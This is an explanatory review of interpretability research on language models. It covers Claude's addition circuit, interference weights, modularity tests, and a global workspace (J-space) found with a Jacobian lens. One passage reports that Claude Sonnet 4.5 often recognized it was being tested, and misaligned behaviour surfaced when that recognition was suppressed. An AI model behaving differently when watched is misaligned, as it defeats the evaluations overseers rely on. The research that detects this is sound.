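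The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a lookup table. Some step like this is mathematically necessary, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature, receiving input only from the two numbers, were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two sums provide the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those wrong sums must also pass the threshold.

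The researchers then took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This result supports the idea that general rules can be read from a model's connections, although it covers a very small part of what Claude can do.

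Claude also uses this wiring outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6 + 9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Understanding the addition circuit therefore explains part of how Claude dates citations. Researchers don't yet know how Claude recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

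Addition may also have a simpler description. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs show a lookup table instead, because transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features. The curve that Claude uses to count characters was also split into separate features.

### Why the wider map is hard to read

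Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues found most virtual weights hard to understand. In a small 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections from a feature for naming games led to apparently unrelated features. The main cause is interference. Suppose a network stores five features as the corners of a pentagon, and a later layer reads each one along the direction in which it was stored. The virtual weight from each feature is 1 to its own copy, about 0.31 to each of the two neighbouring features, and about −0.81 to each of the other two. Only five of the 25 weights are useful, and the other 20 exist because the features share two dimensions.

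In a large model, two features that never occur together can have a large virtual weight that never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out such weights with a correction called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

TWERA = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the earlier and later features, averaged over many tokens. If the two are never active together, the result is zero. After the correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

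Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to study how Claude refuses harmful requests. They found that features for particular kinds of harm feed into more general features for harmful requests, which feed into features for refusing. This resembles the "unioning over cases" motif from the dog-head circuit, and is one of the few signs of such a motif in a large language model's fixed wiring.

The TWERA correction works badly for inhibition. If one feature reliably switches off another, the two are seldom active together, so TWERA shrinks the connection between them. The link from known answers to "can't answer" is inhibitory, so a map corrected with TWERA could miss the default circuits. TWERA also gives high scores to some tiny virtual weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together.

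The graphs also take attention patterns as given and do not explain them. On the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes another "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", so the method misses the crucial step of an induction head. The basic virtual weights also omit everything that attention carries between positions.

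### Interference in a tiny model

A weight's size is not enough to identify it as interference. Olah and colleagues found that useful and interfering weights overlapped in size in the more realistic of their toy networks. When they trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points, only the useful weights tended to agree between the two. The most reliable test is to remove each weight and measure the effect, but with 30 million features there are hundreds of trillions of pairs to test.

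Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to test much more closely. Expanding it into virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights, because every pair gets its own. The table from 4,096 tokens to 4,096 possible next tokens alone has almost 17 million entries.

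The clearest demonstration so far of an interference weight in a trained transformer involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model can correctly predict "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this connection, but whenever it does affect the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

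The researchers then removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with those that had the least effect on its output. The original model's prediction error was about 3.3 nats at the end of training.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

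Most of the weights are nearly useless, but the rest are still far too many to inspect. In a random sample, about 48% of weights reduced the error on average. Counting only the statistically clear cases still leaves tens of millions. A more optimistic estimate is that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. That is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and the estimate ignores how the weights interact.

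So even a perfect filter for interference would not make this model readable. Turner and colleagues think researchers need better units than individual tokens and features. For example, if tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, one connection between groups might replace thousands between tokens. But researchers may then need to know the families before they can read the weights, which is a problem for Olah's hope of using the weights to find them.

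Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. A guarantee about everything a model might do would have to cover those inputs.

### Whether to continue with full reverse engineering

Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even on fairly simple prompts. Researchers disagree about how to respond. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Neel Nanda's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and saw no sign that the errors of dictionary learning would go away. It now prefers tasks that have a measurable result and relate to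 a practical safety problem.

Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests, but the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but it doesn't show that such understanding would be enough to rule out a problem nobody had thought to look for.

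Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding unexpected things, and gives planning as an example. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, sometimes activates features for a possible final word before it starts the second line. When they inserted features for a different word in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Google DeepMind does not think ambitious work should stop, but would judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.

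One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone can say what they will be good for. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, arguing that this makes it much easier to find out what is going on. He thinks the field is making good progress towards simple and faithful circuits, partly through his own work on transformers trained with most of their weights set to zero. Turner and colleagues say that this training makes circuits easier to interpret but models less capable, although the trade-off improves with larger models. They also cite a replication by Drori, which found that the resulting circuits can misrepresent what the model does.

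A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold. Olah's comparison with a database partly answers this, since a person can understand how a database works without knowing every entry. Researchers understand the addition circuit in nearly this way, through general rules that cover thousands of sums and can be checked against individual weights. Nobody has yet found such rules for most of what Claude does.

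## Evidence from measuring and disabling parts of a network

Attribution graphs are built up from single features. Researchers can also start with a whole network and test whether it divides into modules, before they understand any of its circuits. The two main ways of doing this support different conclusions.

### Two tests of modularity

One way to measure large-scale structure is to treat the network as a graph of linked neurons or features, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A common score is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected there by chance. If 80% of links fall inside groups and 50% would by chance, the score is 0.3. The comparison with chance matters because a search for groups will find some in almost any graph. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), which recommends neuroscience methods to language model researchers,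 points out that neuroscientists treat the choice of comparison as part of the method. A high score shows that the links are clustered, but the clusters may not do different jobs.

The other method is ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see which abilities it loses. Suppose removing part A ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact. A might be an arithmetic module, or arithmetic might be more fragile than grammar and fail first whichever part is removed. If removing another part, B, ruins grammar but leaves arithmetic intact, the result is a double dissociation, which rules out the second explanation. This is good evidence that the two abilities depend on separable parts of the network, although it doesn't explain how either part works.

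### Features that are active together

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (ICML 2026), Deng and Jin used the first method on two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B. They used transcoders to extract 16,384 features from each layer, ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models, and linked features in the same layer that tended to be active together.

Both models had four properties that neuroscientists have found in the cortex, at similar values. Their features formed communities, a few hubs had far more links than the rest, and a short chain of links joined most pairs of features despite the clustering. The fourth property was a mismatch between which features were active together and how the network was wired. Many hubs and communities also had recognizable meanings, such as those related to syntax or word forms.

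The fourth property is a reason for caution about the other three, because features that are active together need not be connected. The links in these graphs can't be direct connections, since features in the same layer don't receive input from each other. Joint activity also produces clusters easily. If A is usually active with B, and B with C, then A and C will often be active together. The likeness to the cortex is therefore only weak evidence that the communities are modules.

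*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test. The researchers linked features across the layers of Gemma-2-2b, excluding those active on more than 1% of tokens, and treated each connected cluster as a possible module. For the word "love", the top three clusters for each language represented either the word or the language, much like the "token X in language Y" neurons. The researchers then used the clusters to steer the model's output.

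### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit that describes how a model does a task should involve mostly the same units from one example to the next. Removing it should also harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), they tested both on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five open models with up to 4 billion parameters.

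For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated which 10% of the model's units mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the units that were in that top 10% in at least half of the examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons), for single neurons and, in one model, for sparse autoencoder features.

| Unit | Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
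|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 4% | 29 points |
| Features (Gemma-2-2B only) | slightly more than for neurons | 28% of original accuracy |

Components are consistent partly because they are coarse. These models have between 234 and 1,188 of them, and a single block contains thousands of neurons that almost any task might need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were blocks of neurons. Addition was a partial exception, as it lost 95% of its accuracy when the components in its circuit but not in another task's were removed, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

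The components identified as important also depended heavily on the method. Li and Subramani estimated importance in two ways, and the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The contrast between components and neurons held under both methods, but the methods agreed too little on the components to give a good basis for calling any one list "the circuit" for a task.

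The low consistency of neurons and features may matter less than it seems. In Claude's addition circuit, for example, two sums can use different features in the same way, and Li and Subramani's measure would count this as inconsistency. A test that treated whole feature families as units might find higher consistency.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found more order in larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers chose 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a contrasting example. On average, this reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other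 domains.

The difference held in both directions for every domain, so this is a double dissociation on a large scale. It was clearest for language, whose neurons affected other language tasks by 20.4% and other domains by less than 0.5%. It was smaller for social reasoning, whose neurons affected other social reasoning tasks by 7.9% and other domains by 2.0%. Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain the pattern, but GPT-2, which can handle the vocabulary but not the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. The reasoning domains mostly use different neurons in the same middle and late layers, so dividing the model by layer would not separate them.

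Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance, whereas *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B without specifying any behaviours beforehand. The search found thousands of small groups of neurons for things like grammatical agreement, fixed phrases and copying. On only 10.3% of new prompts did a group of at most 128 neurons pass tests of being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer.

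### Modules that no single neuron shows

A search among individual neurons can miss modules. Suppose a network uses a quantity a for one task and b for another, and its two neurons store a + b and a − b. Removing either neuron harms both tasks. But a and b lie along perpendicular directions, so removing one of those directions would leave the other quantity intact.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity, each broader than the one before:

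- At the unit level, the two functions use separate sets of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, a rotation separates them into perpendicular subspaces (sets of directions), as in the example above.
- At the linear level, the subspaces can meet at other angles. If the neurons stored a + b and a + 2b, no rotation would separate the two quantities, but simple arithmetic still would.

They tested these levels on small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers fitted a transformation so that one subspace contained enough information for the first task and another contained enough for the second. They then removed each subspace while the network ran and scored the double dissociation, with 0 meaning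 none.

| Function applied by each neuron | Neurons | Rotation | Any linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smoothed ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (an S-shaped curve) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Saha and colleagues found a clear but partial separation in the tanh networks, which earlier researchers had concluded were not modular after studying single neurons. The fitting is imperfect, since every rotation is also a linear transformation, and the best linear score for softplus should therefore be at least as high as the rotation score of 0.73.

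They report a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models, but on weaker evidence. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared its grammar and whether those in the other shared its meaning, but they did not test how removing the subspaces changed the models' behaviour. The neighbour comparison shows that the information is separable, but it does not establish a double dissociation.

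Saha and colleagues' result is compatible with Li and Subramani's, because a network could use different neurons for different examples and still keep two tasks in separate subspaces. But Saha and colleagues separated only two functions at a time and leave open whether the method extends to more. If every pair of tasks needed its own rotation, it would be hard to say that the network had modules in Olah's sense.

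The fitting could also create the separation it is meant to detect. To reduce this risk, Saha and colleagues tested on data they had not used for fitting and limited how far the transformation could stretch the space. The ablations also guard against it, because the original network, with its weights unchanged, has to perform one task after the other task's subspace is removed. The language results lack this check and depend more on controls. A good control would be to fit the same transformation to an untrained network or to randomly labelled examples, where there should be no modules to find. Saha and colleagues report control experiments for their vision models and conclude from them that the fitting reveals structure that was already there.

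### The Jacobian lens

If a model has specialized parts, they need some way to share results. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, describes the brain as many specialized processors that work in parallel, plus a small shared channel whose contents are available to all of them. The July 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar channel in Claude. This channel, called the J-space, consists of concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

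They found it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream at one layer and token position. Calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
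3. Multiply J by W, the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Each row of WJ is a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say one particular token, now or later.
4. To read the model's activity h at that layer, calculate W · norm(Jh), where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and rank the tokens by score.

The averaging separates a concept's general effect on what the model says from its effect on one prompt. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the concept of a spider mainly helps the model say "8". On other prompts it would help with other words, and these effects should largely average out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider". The lens does show "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider"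 direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered "6". Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions together could describe almost any activity. The researchers therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as activity that is a sum of only a few lens directions, usually at most 25, each with a positive strength.

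### A band of layers, a small capacity and broad connections

The researchers make three claims about the J-space's structure. The first is that it works as a workspace only in a band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before this band, the lens gives mostly noise, and after it, mainly the next token. Since the lens might simply fail in early layers, they also ran a test without it. They gave the model a blend of two country names in place of one. In early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the 38% mark it switched sharply to one country or the other.

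The second claim is that the J-space has limited capacity. About 25 lens directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Many of the 25 correspond to related words. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all layers in the band, and only one or two in any single layer.

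The third claim is that the J-space has unusually broad connections. Within the band, the next block of neurons amplifies lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Certain attention heads also copy J-space contents between token positions. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, Claude could report a concept they had inserted in only 9% of trials, down from 54%. Disabling random heads had no such effect.

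Some of this breadth probably follows from the method. The lens selects directions that have a large average effect on later output, which requires later parts of the network to respond to them. The experiments on what the model does with J-space contents are therefore more convincing. In one, the researchers located the unstated intermediate step in answering a question without using the lens, and split its representation in two. The part inside the J-space carried 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on 6% when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

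### What survives without the J-space

The researchers disabled the J-space by removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was about to say, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. When they ablated the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Claude still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

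This is only a single dissociation. Nobody has removed the other 90% and found that reasoning survives while fluency fails, so multi-step reasoning could be more fragile than fluency. The swaps are better evidence, because damage to a fragile ability would cause errors of all kinds, whereas replacing "spider" with "ant" produces the right answer for an ant.

Swaps also show that Claude can use the same information with or without the J-space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. With the same swap, Claude still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The same is true of the character count Claude uses to break lines. While Claude is only continuing the text, no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line breaks.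 If someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers call tasks "automatic" if performance holds up and "flexible" if it drops, but they cannot predict which kind a new task will be. Performance dropped on trivia questions, even though answering them looks like simple recall.

### Limits and outside assessments

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts. They regard the lens as an approximation to the model's true workspace, and they don't know how concepts enter that workspace. They found no clearly separate processors feeding into it, like the ones for vision or movement in the brain theory.

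Anthropic invited several experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, see many close parallels, including limited capacity, broad connections, and a division of labour between flexible and routine processing. They also point out differences. The brain theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space is a set of directions in neurons that also do other work. The brain's workspace also relies on loops that sustain activity, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers.

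In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 concepts was far more than the three or four items people can hold in working memory, and that the paper had not shown sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Anthropic then added analyses, including one of blended country names. Dehaene and Naccache now think the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas at a time, but they still say all-or-nothing entry "remains to be fully demonstrated".

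Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic has released its code, so other groups can test the rest.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Eleos AI, raise a more basic problem in the same collection. In the original theory, broadcasting means sending information to every module. If a language model consists of many overlapping circuits instead, it is unclear what the J-space broadcasts to, or whether it coordinates anything. The groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found for language and for different kinds of reasoning could be such modules. But the two teams studied different models, and neither tested whether these groups communicate through a J-space.
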